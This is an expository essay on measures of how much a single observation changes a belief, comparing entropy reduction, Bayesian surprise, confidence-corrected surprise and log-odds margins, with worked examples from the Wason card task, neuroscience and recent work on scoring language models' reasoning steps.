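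Hardening also affects a fixed list of answers. Suppose an observation is 98 times as probable under B as under any other answer. If B starts at 1%, as in the swap, the surprise is 1.60 nats. If B starts at 0.01%, the surprise is only 0.035 nats. Surprise accurately measures how much the belief changed, which was very little in the second case, but it doesn't measure the strength of the evidence, which was the same in both cases.

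One way to keep a model's belief from becoming too firm to move is to have the model gradually forget old data. *Preferred music listening is associated with perceptual learning enhancement* uses such a model to relate surprise to brain activity as people hear a sequence of 288 sounds. Forgetting suits a stream of similar events better than a chain of reasoning, in which an early step can matter as much as a late one.

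Faraji and colleagues propose *confidence-corrected surprise* instead. It replaces the new belief with the belief of a naive observer, who starts with equal probabilities and sees only the latest observation:

S = D(old‖naive)

The naive observer has no history, so accumulated data cannot reduce the measure. Faraji et al. give the example of three colleagues waiting to hear which of four candidates will be the next chief executive. One gives the first candidate a 75% chance, and another has no opinion. Both give the second candidate a 25% chance. If the second candidate wins, the surprisal is the same for both, but the confidence-corrected surprise is 0.82 nats higher for the committed colleague. This matches the intuition that someone without expectations has little to be surprised about.

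Confidence-corrected surprise can also guide learning. In the 2016 preprint of *Balancing New Against Old Information*, simulated agents explored a maze of 16 rooms that occasionally switched between two layouts. An ordinary Bayesian learner became steadily more certain and ended up with an average of the two layouts. An agent that gave more weight to new data when confidence-corrected surprise was high learned one of the layouts to a set accuracy in under 1,000 steps. A more elaborate statistical method took ten times as long but was more accurate in the end.

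Confidence-corrected surprise has a serious drawback as a score for steps. The table lists the scores, in nats, that three observations would get for a model that holds the first belief in the swap.

| Observation | Bayesian surprise | Confidence-corrected surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 98 times as probable under A as under the others | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Equally probable under all four answers | 0 | 1.27 |
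| 98 times as probable under B as under the others | 1.60 | 4.45 |

The correction works as intended for the evidence against A. If the model were even more confident, with A at 99.98% and B at 0.01%, the corrected reading would rise slightly to 4.61, while Bayesian surprise would fall to 0.035. But a completely uninformative observation scores 1.27 nats, because a confident belief is always far from a uniform one. An agent nearly certain of its answer would get this score for every irrelevant web page it opened.

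The naive observer is also hard to construct. Wang and colleagues note that the result depends heavily on the prior, and that choosing one is often difficult and subjective. They raise the same objection to *Bayes factor surprise*, which divides the probability of the observation under a naive belief by its probability under the current one. It is hard to make a language model scorer naive by showing it only the latest step, because a step that begins "so the second case is impossible" means little on its own, and the question alone may already lead the model to favour an answer.

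## The dispute over how much information one observation carries

The debate over whether to use entropy reduction or Bayesian surprise predates language models. In the 1990s, psychologists debated which measure to use for a four-card puzzle, and neuroscientists debated which to use for a neuron's individual responses.

### Four cards and a rule

In Wason's selection task, which dates from the 1960s, an experimenter lays out four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 2 and 7. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, so the logically correct choices are the A and the 7. The 2 cannot break the rule, whatever letter is on its other side.

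Few people choose this way. In the results that Oaksford and Chater (1994) cite in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, 4% of participants picked exactly the A and the 7, 46% picked the A and the 2, and 33% picked only the A. Many psychologists read this as irrationality, but Oaksford and Chater thought the choices might be sensible. They described the participant as weighing two hypotheses, that the rule holds and that letters and numbers are unrelated. Each card then has an expected information gain, which is the drop in entropy over the two hypotheses, averaged over what might be on the back.

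Suppose four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The alternative is that letters and numbers are independent. Each hypothesis starts at 50%, 10% of cards have a vowel, and 20% of consonants are paired with an even number. Turning the A either refutes the rule or raises its probability to 83%, and the expected information gain is 0.42 nats. The expected gain is 0.049 nats for the 2, 0.036 for the 7 and zero for the K. People also choose the A most often, followed by the 2, the 7 and the K.

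The 2 is more informative than the 7 here only because vowels and even numbers are assumed to be rare. Oaksford and Chater compare the task to finding out whether eating tripe makes people sick. Few people eat tripe, so learning that a sick person ate some is informative, while a healthy person probably ate none whether or not tripe makes people sick. But if 5 letters in 26 are vowels and half of all numbers are even, the same calculation gives 0.072 nats for the 7 and 0.011 for the 2. The defence of the participants therefore depends on their treating the properties in a rule as rare, which Oaksford and Chater think is a reasonable habit from everyday life.

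### The objection from Evans and Over

Evans and Over (1996), in *Rationality in the Selection Task*, called expected entropy reduction psychologically implausible and, more importantly here, the wrong standard. They wanted a measure of epistemic utility, meaning the value of knowledge to the person who gains it. Their normative argument comes to this:

1. If entropy reduction measures the value of an observation, then an observation that leaves entropy unchanged is worth no more than one that changes nothing, and an observation that raises entropy is worth less.
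2. Some observations change a belief substantially while entropy stays the same or rises.
3. Such observations can be worth more than ones that change nothing.
4. So entropy reduction does not measure the value of an observation.

In *Information and Inaccuracy*, Roche and Shogenji take up the objection with a five-hypothesis case, which they say is similar to one Evans and Over used. One hypothesis starts at 60% and the others at 10% each. If an experiment brings all five to 20%, entropy rises by 0.38 nats. If it instead swaps the probabilities of the leading hypothesis and one of the others, entropy does not change, so the experiment scores zero, the same as one that changes no probabilities. A journal editor who went by entropy reduction would therefore rate a paper that found nothing above one that lowered the leading hypothesis to 20%, and Roche and Shogenji think no sensible editor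 would do that. The same problem arises in the card task, which has two hypotheses, if the probability of the rule goes from 25% to 75%, because entropy is again unchanged.

The second premise is arithmetic and the third seems hard to deny, which leaves the first to dispute. One could answer that entropy reduction was only meant to measure certainty, not value. Oaksford and Chater couldn't easily give this answer, because they were using entropy reduction to argue that people choose the right cards.

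### What the reply conceded

Oaksford and Chater (1996) replied in *Rational explanation of the selection task* that an equivalent measure meets the normative objection. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new belief and the old, which is Bayesian surprise. Roche and Shogenji describe the reply as giving up the idea that information is a reduction in uncertainty. That is a real concession, because it allows the back of a card to be informative even if it leaves the participant less sure. (The two sides also argued over whether the model fits particular experiments, and Oaksford and Chater modified the model to deal with those.)

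The predictions still held because the model ranks cards by an average over their possible backs, and both measures have the same average for a consistent reasoner. Suppose someone already gives the rule a probability of 80% and turns over the 2 card, with the other figures as before. A consonant on the back would lower that probability to 74%, for an entropy reduction of −0.072 nats and a surprise of 0.010. A vowel would raise it to 93%, for a reduction of 0.259 and a surprise of 0.072. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives an average of 0.029 nats for both measures.

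The concession made little difference to Oaksford and Chater's account of the task. Participants never turn the cards over, so there is no result to score. In most of their analyses, Oaksford and Chater also started the two hypotheses at 50% each, and the measures agree on every outcome when the old belief is uniform. The card choices therefore give no evidence about which of the two measures people use, if they use either.

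### Before the observation and after it

The difference between an expected result and an actual one also came up in August 1998 on the Uncertainty in AI community's mailing list. Dodier (1998) was writing software for Bayesian networks, which link many uncertain quantities by their probabilities, and had planned to report the information gained from each piece of evidence as a drop in entropy. But evidence can also raise entropy, so Dodier asked whether any quantity always increases as evidence is absorbed.

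Omohundro (1998) answered with an example that has two variables, X and Y, each either 0 or 1. The probability that Y is 1 starts at 75%, so Y's entropy is 0.81 bits. Learning that X is 1 lowers that probability to 50% and raises Y's entropy to 1 bit. Omohundro attributed the rise to looking at Y alone, which discards information about how X and Y vary together. The entropy of the pair falls from 1.5 bits to 1.

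Less than two weeks later, Omohundro posted a counterexample to that explanation. One combination of X and Y has a probability of 98% and two others have 1% each, so the entropy of the pair is 0.16 bits. If an observation rules out the 98% combination, the other two have a probability of 50% each, and the entropy rises to 1 bit. "Most disturbing!" Omohundro wrote. The result is less disturbing given the limit on near-certain beliefs, which start with almost no entropy to lose.

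D'Ambrosio (1998) wondered whether the problem came from rescaling the surviving probabilities to add up to one. Without rescaling, the entropy formula gives 0.13 bits, which is lower than 0.16. However, the unscaled numbers no longer form a belief, so it is unclear what their entropy would measure.

Shachter (1998) gave the more useful answer, distinguishing expected entropy before the observation (*ex ante*) from entropy after it (*ex post*). In Omohundro's first example, X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and learning that it is 0 would settle Y. Ex ante, the entropy of Y is expected to fall from 0.81 bits to 0.5, but if X turns out to be 1, it rises to 1 bit. Szolovits (1998) made the same point about medical-style testing, where a doctor can expect a test to reduce uncertainty and still get a contradictory result. Horvitz (1998) had offered expected utility as the quantity that never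 gets worse, but Shachter noted that this guarantee also holds only ex ante.

Adding up Bayesian surprise across steps is one answer to Dodier's question, since the surprise at each step is never negative. Learning that X is 1 gives a surprise of 0.21 bits about Y in Omohundro's first example and 5.64 bits about the pair in the counterexample.

Shachter's guarantee about expected entropy averages over the reasoner's own predictions of what it will observe. Gureckis Lab points out that entropy can rise on average in practice if those predictions fit the world badly. It describes simulations by Fred Callaway in which the starting belief was so far off that every early data point was surprising. A model that is nearly certain of a wrong answer is in much the same position.

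### Why neuroscientists wanted the numbers to add up

A neuron's response is an observation about what the animal is looking at. By the late 1990s, neuroscientists commonly measured the information in one response with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure Oaksford and Chater had just retreated to. In *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, DeWeese and Meister (1999) objected that this measure is seriously flawed because the amounts of information it gives for successive observations do not sum to the amount it gives for all of them together.

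Suppose an object is equally likely to be moving left or right. A neuron gives a response that is nine times as probable if the object is moving right as if it is moving left, which raises the probability of "right" to 90%. Its second response is evidence as strong as the first, either for right again or for left. The table gives the scores in nats.

| Second response | Measure | First score | Second score | Sum | Both responses scored as one |
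|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours right | Entropy reduction | 0.368 | 0.259 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| Favours right | Bayesian surprise | 0.368 | 0.066 | 0.434 | 0.627 |
| Favours left | Entropy reduction | 0.368 | −0.368 | 0 | 0 |
| Favours left | Bayesian surprise | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.879 | 0 |

The entropy reductions from two successive observations sum to the total reduction because the entropy of the intermediate belief cancels. Bayesian surprise has no such cancellation, so the sum of two surprises can be smaller or larger than the surprise of the combined update. When the two responses contradict each other, the observer returns to its original belief, but the two surprises still sum to 0.879 nats.

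DeWeese and Meister wanted additivity both on theoretical grounds and for analyzing population codes. A researcher who studies many neurons wants to know how much each one contributes to the information they convey together, and these contributions are hard to interpret if they do not sum to the total. They proposed entropy reduction in place of the divergence and proved that it is the only additive definition. In recordings from a motion-sensitive neuron in the primate cortex, the two definitions measured very different aspects of the neural code.

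If the measure is to be additive, some observations must carry negative information. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) accepts this and calls such responses misinformative, meaning that they increase uncertainty. In the table, additivity requires keeping the −0.368, which cancels the earlier gain.

### Additivity or non-negativity

Entropy reduction and surprise both average to the mutual information. According to *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), DeWeese and Meister also proved that the divergence is the only measure with this average that is never negative, so no other such measure can have both properties.

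There is a fairly short way to see why. Suppose that a score depends only on the old and new beliefs and always averages to the mutual information. It can differ from Bayesian surprise only by a correction that averages to zero whenever the possible new beliefs average to the old one. Such a correction must have the form

Σ c(a) · (new(a) − old(a))

where the weights c(a) may depend on the old belief but not on the new one. Entropy reduction is the case c(a) = ln old(a), which is the transfer term from the previous section with its sign reversed. Now consider a very small step. If we halve the step, the correction halves, but surprise falls to about a quarter. For small enough steps the correction is therefore larger than the surprise, and reversing the step's direction reverses the correction's sign. Unless the correction is always zero, some small step must score below zero.

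Researchers therefore have to choose between additivity and non-negativity, and those who agree on the mathematics have chosen differently. Blachman (1968), in *The amount of information that y gives about X*, showed that the two requirements lead to different measures, and preferred the non-negative one as more useful and more widely accepted. DeWeese and Meister (1999) preferred the additive one.

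Laquitaine, Azeglio and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models*, still list both properties as axioms. They argue that a response can refine a belief but cannot undo information, and that negative terms make results hard to interpret because they cancel positive ones. Their measure satisfies both axioms, but it assigns information to each possible stimulus rather than each response, so it does not provide the missing score for a single observation.

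The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Bezzi (2018), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, considers a place cell in a rat's hippocampus, which fires when the rat is in one part of a track and is silent elsewhere. The rat's position is the observation and the cell's firing rate is the unknown. The rate can vary widely inside that part of the track, so learning that the rat is there can make the rate harder to predict. Entropy reduction is then negative, and that part of the track ranks as the least informative position. It ranks as by far the most informative when measured by the divergence, which fits the usual description of what such a cell encodes. Bezzi concludes that the right measure depends on which aspect of the code a researcher wants to study.

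### Information as a reduction in inaccuracy

Roche and Shogenji find neither side of the original argument satisfactory. They start from the principle that acquiring more information improves our epistemic position, other things being equal. Entropy reduction violates this principle, as the journal editor's case shows. Divergence is consistent with it, but the idea of "how far the belief moved" does not justify choosing this particular divergence, since one could just as well add up the absolute changes in probability, or their squares.

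These alternatives disagree about which observations are informative. Suppose three answers start with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. One result moves ten percentage points from the second answer to the third, for a Bayesian surprise of 0.175 nats. Another moves twenty points from the second answer to the first, for a surprise of only 0.083 nats. The first result is about twice as informative as the second by Bayesian surprise, but half as informative by the sum of absolute changes. Roche and Shogenji also show that using squared changes removes the general guarantee that processing data cannot create information.

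They measure inaccuracy. If answer a is true, the inaccuracy of a belief p is −ln p(a), which is zero when p(a) = 1 and grows as p(a) falls. Since nobody knows which answer is true, they take the expected inaccuracy, weighted by the new probabilities, which are the best available after an observation. The old belief then has an expected inaccuracy of −Σ new(a) ln old(a), and the new belief has −Σ new(a) ln new(a). In the swap these are 4.57 and 0.12 nats, a difference of 4.45 nats. This difference equals the Bayesian surprise, in the swap and at every other step.

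Roche and Shogenji therefore arrive at the formula Oaksford and Chater used in their reply, but give a better reason for it. The logarithm is the only smooth score that depends solely on the probability of the true answer and is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score only if they report what they believe. The simpler score 1 − p(a) is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who assigns two answers probabilities of 80% and 20% expects an inaccuracy of 0.32 from reporting them but only 0.20 from claiming certainty in the likelier answer.

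Roche and Shogenji claim this uniqueness only for applications in which the true answer's probability alone should count. That limit seems reasonable for a model that has to pick one answer from a list. Someone who also cares how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong answers can use another strictly proper rule, the Brier score, and the same derivation then gives the sum of squared changes.

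A more serious problem for language models is that the measure uses the new belief to evaluate the update, so every update counts as an improvement, even a bad one. In the swap, the actual inaccuracy falls by ln 98, or 4.58 nats, if B is the correct answer and rises by the same amount if A is. The figure of 4.45 is the average reduction weighted by the new belief's probabilities, so it would be the same if the model had just reasoned its way to a mistake. Roche and Shogenji have in mind someone who learns a true proposition, whereas a step in a model's reasoning may be false.

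In *Bayesians Too Should Follow Wason*, Vindrola and Crupi have since returned to the card task, scoring each possible choice of cards by how much it is expected to reduce inaccuracy. They recover the earlier accounts, including Oaksford and Chater's, as special cases, and conclude that Wason was right and that the usual choices are mistakes. Oaksford and Chater's review, *Optimal data selection*, had already reached the opposite conclusion, using a revision of their original model that allows the rule to have exceptions.

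Vindrola and Crupi trace this disagreement to auxiliary assumptions. One is whether the rule concerns only the four cards on the table, as Wason intended, or a larger deck from which they came. If only the four cards matter, turning the 2 is much harder to justify. The change of measure does not explain the disagreement, since with the logarithmic score the expected reduction in inaccuracy equals the expected reduction in entropy.

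### Settled, moved or closer to the truth

Much of the dispute goes away once we separate three properties of a step: how much more settled the belief becomes, how far it moves, and how much closer it comes to the truth. Entropy reduction measures the first and Bayesian surprise the second. We can measure the third with ln(new/old), where old and new are the correct answer's probabilities before and after the step. This is the actual fall in inaccuracy. The table shows four steps, with B as the correct answer and all values in nats.

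| Step | More settled | Distance moved | Closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap, from A to B | 0 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| The swap undone, from B to A | 0 | 4.45 | −4.58 |
| From 98% on A to a near tie between A and B | −0.61 | 1.60 | 3.91 |
| From 25% on each answer to 98% on A | 1.27 | 1.27 | −3.22 |

*The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* describes a model of neurons that respond to a rare stimulus, which shows the same pattern as the third row. The first weak evidence raises the entropy of the belief because it conflicts with what was expected, but it also raises the probability of the true stimulus relative to the others.

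Everyone in the dispute would accept the numbers in this table. DeWeese and Meister needed contributions that sum to a total, which entropy reduction provides. Evans and Over needed to measure the value of an observation, and they were right that entropy reduction does not do this. The sides' factual disagreements are about other matters, such as how participants understand the rule on the cards.

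But the disagreement is also partly substantive, because a measure that suits one purpose can be badly wrong for another. A training reward, for example, should presumably favour steps that bring a model closer to the truth, and neither of the other two columns in the table measures that.

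## Margins and the direction of a change

Entropy reduction and Bayesian surprise have no direction, because neither formula singles out an answer. A margin compares the probabilities of two answers, a and b, which gives it a direction. The *probability margin* is the difference p(a) − p(b), which runs from −1 to 1. The *log-odds margin* is the log-odds defined earlier, ln(p(a)/p(b)). Both are positive when a is more probable than b.

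### Choosing the pair

The two common ways to choose a and b give very different results. A *leader margin* compares the currently most probable answer with the second most probable. A *named margin* compares the same two answers throughout. The table shows both margins for the swap.

| Margin | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader margin, probability | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Leader margin, log-odds | 4.585 | 4.585 | 0 |
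| Named margin (A against B), probability | 0.97 | −0.97 | −1.94 |
| Named margin (A against B), log-odds | 4.585 | −4.585 | −9.17 |

Like entropy, the leader margin does not detect the swap, because both depend on the sizes of the probabilities and not on which answers have them.

That is no drawback when the aim is only to detect uncertainty. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *MixReasoning*, switch a model between detailed and concise reasoning according to how concentrated its next-token predictions are. They tried entropy, the leader margin and the highest probability as alternative triggers for Qwen3-8B. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the three gave almost the same accuracy, between 63.3% and 64.2%. (Their own measure of concentration reached 67.3%, and it too ignores which token leads.)

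A named margin can show the direction of a change. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. They took the difference between the model's final scores for the two letters, which is a log-odds margin, and used regression to estimate how much a letter at each position had moved it. Entropy could not have supported this analysis because it does not show which letter the model favours. The last few letters counted far more than the rest when the models answered directly, but all positions counted almost equally when they reasoned first.

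The counting task has only two possible answers, so the margin compares those two. When there are more possible answers and no answer key, one option is to compare the most probable answer before the step with the most probable answer after it. This works for pivots, where the most probable answer changes, but if it stays the same, someone still has to choose a second answer to compare it with.

### Why log-odds do not saturate

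As noted earlier, Bayes' rule multiplies each answer's probability by p(o|a)/p(o) after an observation o. Dividing the result for a by the result for b cancels p(o), and taking logarithms gives:

ln(new(a)/new(b)) = ln(old(a)/old(b)) + ln(p(o|a)/p(o|b))

The last term depends only on how well each answer predicts the observation, so a given observation moves the log-odds margin by the same amount whatever the starting belief, even a near-certain one.

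In *Weight of Evidence*, Good calls this last term the *weight of evidence* and states the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Alan Turing introduced a unit for it in 1941, as part of the work he and Good did on breaking German codes. In Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015 edition), a piece of evidence is worth one deciban if it multiplies the odds by 10^(1/10), about 1.26. According to Good, this is roughly the smallest weight of evidence that a person can perceive. One nat is 4.34 decibans, so the swap is a change of almost 40 decibans.

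Good also argues that the weight of evidence is the right measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He requires that the measure depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and that the final probability of the hypothesis depend only on this measure and the initial probability. The measure must then be a function of the likelihood ratio. If the weights of successive pieces of evidence must also sum to their combined weight, the measure has to be the logarithm of that ratio, apart from the choice of unit.

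The change in probability fails this test. Good points out that a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 and a rise from 3/4 to 1 are both changes of 1/4, but only the second requires conclusive evidence.

The weight of evidence is also the difference between two surprisals. Arbital's *Shift towards the hypothesis of least surprise* gives an example in which 1/8 of oysters with pearls are blue, as are 1/4 of empty ones. A blue oyster then has a surprisal of 3 bits if it contains a pearl and 2 bits if it is empty, so seeing one moves the log-odds by 1 bit towards "empty". If the shares were 4% and 8%, both surprisals would be higher, but the difference would still be 1 bit. The improbable wording of a long web page cancels out in the same way, provided it is equally improbable under both answers. (Arbital uses the name "Bayesian surprise" for surprisal, which invites confusion with the divergence.)

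All this assumes that the model updates by Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) both test this assumption by comparing the log-odds movement with the log of the likelihood ratio. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes one way the assumption can fail. When a prompt contains N examples of a concept, the paper models the evidence for that concept as growing in proportion to N^(1−α), which is slower than N. With α = 0.5, four times as many examples would provide only twice the evidence. A language model's log-odds movement therefore measures how far a step moved the model, which may differ from how far Bayes' rule would have moved it.

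### Evidence that confirms a confident belief

The advantage of log-odds is clearest when evidence supports an answer that the model already favours. Suppose there are two answers and a step raises the leader's probability from 0.99 to 0.9999. Bayesian surprise is only 0.0095 nats, but the odds go from 99:1 to 9,999:1. The log-odds margin rises by 4.6 nats, which requires evidence 101 times as probable under the leader as under its rival.

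The next table applies the same evidence to three starting beliefs. All values except the probabilities and the probability margin are in nats.

| Probability of the favoured answer | Change in log-odds margin | Change in probability margin | Bayesian surprise | Entropy reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.505 | 4.62 | 0.99 | 1.64 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 to 0.990 | 4.62 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 to 0.9999 | 4.62 | 0.02 | 0.0095 | 0.055 |

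Whether the change in the last row is large depends on the purpose. It hardly matters for choosing an answer, because the model would give the same one before and after the step. But if the belief is well calibrated, the chance of error has fallen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, which could matter a great deal for a medical diagnosis.

*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) estimates how each turn of an agent's work changes the probability p that the task will succeed. It accumulates evidence as log-odds but assigns credit according to the change in probability. For a small amount of evidence e, that change is roughly p(1−p)·e. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so a turn receives much less credit for the same evidence when success is nearly certain.

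This seems sensible for a reward, because a turn that confirms a near-certain success did little to cause it. In a text-based simulation of household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 89.1% of the time, compared with 81.2% for a standard method that gives every turn the same credit. But Li attributes the gain to other parts of the design, so the gain does not show that probability is a better basis for credit than log-odds.

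### Measures fixed on the correct answer

If the correct answer c is known, we can follow it alone, without naming a rival. *Think or Not?* calls the change in its log-probability *targeted information gain*. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use the same quantity, *true-answer gain*, and add up the probabilities of all valid answers if there are several:

ln(new(c)/old(c))

This is the previous section's measure of getting closer to the truth. *Think or Not?* prints the fraction inverted, so its value is negative when the correct answer gains probability. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) uses ln(new(c)/old(c)) as a reward for each turn when training models to play Twenty Questions.

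True-answer gain shows whether a change is toward or away from the correct answer, but it can never exceed −ln old(c), which is 0.01 nats when that answer already has 99% probability. Good objects to the ratio new/old and its logarithm as measures of support, for much the same reasons that he objects to the change in probability.

Tao and colleagues avoid this saturation by crediting each tool call with ln(d₁/d₂), where d is the remaining gap described earlier. They do this because equal gains in log-probability can remove very different fractions of the gap. Cutting the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 removes half of it, whereas cutting it from 5.1 to 5.0 removes about 2%. The table compares the options for a one-token answer, leaving out the small constant they add to the gap.

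| Probability of the correct answer | True-answer gain | Log ratio of gaps | Change in log-odds against all other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.69 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.08 | 4.39 |
| 0.99 to 0.9999 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.62 |

The change in log-odds is close to true-answer gain when the correct answer is improbable, and to the log ratio of gaps when the correct answer is nearly certain. Setting the small constant to 0.01 would lower the credit in the last row from 4.61 to 0.69, and would also reduce the effect of noise in near-certain beliefs.

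### When falling entropy means progress

We can use true-answer gain to state exactly when entropy reduction indicates progress. The *Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* of Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues is that steps that reduce entropy have a positive true-answer gain on average, though individual steps may still be useless or harmful.

Their proof that this can fail is a short counterexample. A model gives 50% each to a correct and a wrong answer. Its first step is equally likely to raise the correct answer to 90% or lower it to 10%. Entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats either way. But the average true-answer gain is

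½ ln(0.9/0.5) + ½ ln(0.1/0.5) = −0.51

So the model always becomes more certain, but on average it loses ground on the correct answer.

The problem is that the step is unrelated to the truth. Suppose instead that the model takes the helpful step 90% of the time. The average gain is then 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or 0.37 nats, which equals the entropy reduction. Good credits Turing with the general result that the expected weight of evidence in favour of the truth is never negative. This expectation is taken over the observations that the truth would produce, and a model's own reasoning steps need not behave like those observations.

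Sound evidence can support the truth less than expected on a single step. Good considers evidence whose weight is normally distributed, with an average corresponding to multiplying the odds of the truth by 40. There is still about one chance in six that the actual factor is below 2.5. A low or negative true-answer gain on one step is therefore weak evidence that the step was a mistake.

The entropy correlations described earlier suggest that training affects whether real models satisfy the assumption. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six models, and tuning raised the correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on worked solutions to grade-school problems and measured the correlation during training. It began negative, then rose and stayed positive. This is better evidence that training matters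 than the comparison of pretrained and instruction-tuned models, which may differ in other ways.

The researchers also tested whether the correlation arises merely because the text gets longer. They shuffled the tokens of the reasoning so far and measured the belief again. In four models, the correlations fell from between 0.52 and 0.80 to between −0.13 and 0.02. The order of the text therefore matters, although part of the drop may have occurred because shuffled text is so unlike the models' normal input.

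None of these experiments tests the assumption directly, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. A direct test would require estimating the average gain over many possible next steps at each point, which takes a great deal of computation. Even when the correlation over a whole trace is positive, some entropy-reducing steps may lead away from the correct answer.

Conversely, rising entropy does not always mean a lack of progress. *Think or Not?* found that on ProntoQA, a set of logic questions with two possible answers, the entropy of QwQ-32B's answers rose and then fell. The paper suggests that the early steps reduced overconfidence. True-answer gain can help check this explanation, since it is positive if the model was moving away from a wrong answer and negative if it was starting to doubt the right one.

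### Splitting surprise by correctness

Knowing the correct answer also makes Bayesian surprise more informative. Deng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, split it into two parts. Let p be the correct answer's probability before the step and p′ its probability after. Let Q and Q′ be the beliefs over the wrong answers alone, rescaled to add up to one. Then:

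D(new‖old) = [p′ ln(p′/p) + (1−p′) ln((1−p′)/(1−p))] + (1−p′) · D(Q′‖Q)

The bracket is the surprise that remains if we merge all the wrong answers into one, so it measures movement to or from the correct answer. The last term measures how probability has been reshuffled among the wrong answers. In the swap, the split depends on which answer is correct:

| Correct answer | To or from the correct answer | Among wrong answers | Total surprise |
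|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4.42 | 0.03 | 4.45 |
| A | 3.82 | 0.63 | 4.45 |
| C | 0 | 4.45 | 4.45 |

If C is correct, the model has merely exchanged one confident mistake for another, and total surprise gives no hint of this.

Deng and colleagues use the bracket to find critical steps, which they define as steps that shift the belief substantially towards the correct answer. But the bracket is never negative and doesn't show whether the belief moved towards the correct answer or away from it. A fall in the correct answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2 scores 0.83 nats, the same as a rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Giving the bracket the sign of p′ − p would distinguish the two.

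Deng and colleagues estimated p from 16 attempts after each step and trained a vision-language model to concentrate on the highest-scoring steps. This raised scores on five benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.5 points compared with choosing steps by the plain change in probability. The gain is modest but suggests that the logarithms help to pick out useful steps.

### What margins leave out

A named margin does not measure changes in answers outside its pair. If a belief moves from (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01), the margin between A and B is zero before and after, even though C is now the most likely answer and the surprise is 4.36 nats. Reporting the log-odds of every answer against one reference answer avoids this problem, because those numbers together determine the whole belief, but it is less convenient than reporting a single score.

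Another option is to compare one answer with all the others combined. This avoids having to choose a single rival, but the result now depends on the starting belief. Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.5 under A and B and 0.005 under C and D. Starting from 25% each, the log-odds of A against the rest rise by 1.08 nats. Starting from the first belief in the swap, they rise by only 0.68 nats, because B makes up more of the rest and predicts the observation as well as A does.

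A greater obstacle in practice is that a margin requires naming an answer. An answer key is usually available in training and on benchmarks, but not when a model is working on a new problem. Choosing the pair of answers afterwards, by picking the two that moved most, makes steps look more decisive than they were.

Log-odds also turn small errors in tiny probabilities into large movements. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.0001 changes the log-odds about as much as a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, though either could easily be noise. Suppose all 16 sampled continuations end in A before a step, and 15 end in A and one in B after it. If B's estimated probability is given a floor of 0.001, the log-odds margin falls by 4.2 nats, as if the step had provided evidence 67 times as probable under B as under A, while the probability margin falls by only 0.12. Yet even if B's true probability is 0.01 both before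 and after the step, at least one of 16 continuations will end in B about 15% of the time.

The size of a change in log-odds also depends on the scorer's scale, since raising the temperature from 1 to T divides every log-odds margin by T. Xue and colleagues found larger weights when models reasoned before answering, but attributed part of the increase to the wider range of the scores. They therefore compared how the weights were distributed across positions rather than their overall size.

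## Near-certain scorers and what they do to each measure

Log-odds respond strongly to changes in tiny probabilities, which are the ones a near-certain model is most likely to get wrong. A belief is *near one-hot* if almost all its probability is on one answer. A *saturated scorer* is one whose beliefs are near one-hot at most steps, whatever the evidence. With such a scorer, a step usually appears either to change almost nothing or to move almost all the probability to another answer. The apparent size of the change then depends on probabilities close to zero, which may reflect the researcher's settings more than the evidence.

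### Why beliefs come out near one-hot

A model that solves nearly every grade-school problem ought to be nearly certain of its answers. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared sixteen models on four benchmarks and found that the most accurate pairings of model and benchmark had narrower beliefs than average and settled on an answer earlier. But beliefs can also be near one-hot for other reasons, even when the model is often wrong.

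The same comparison found that instruction-tuned models had narrower beliefs, changed leader less often and committed earlier than untuned models. The comparison was descriptive, so other differences between the models may have contributed.

Reinforcement learning probably makes models even more certain, because a reward for correct answers favours certainty. If the evidence makes A 80% likely, a model that always answers A gets more reward on average than one that answers A only 80% of the time. The score 1 − p(a), discussed earlier, has the same flaw, but the logarithmic score used in pretraining does not. Many reinforcement learning recipes also penalise straying too far from the starting model, so the strength of the effect varies.

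Feng and colleagues told their models to wait until the evidence ruled out every other diagnosis before answering. Their probe supplies the start of a reply that commits the model to answering, even at turns where the model waited. This opening implies that the evidence is conclusive, which may well raise the probability of the leading diagnosis.

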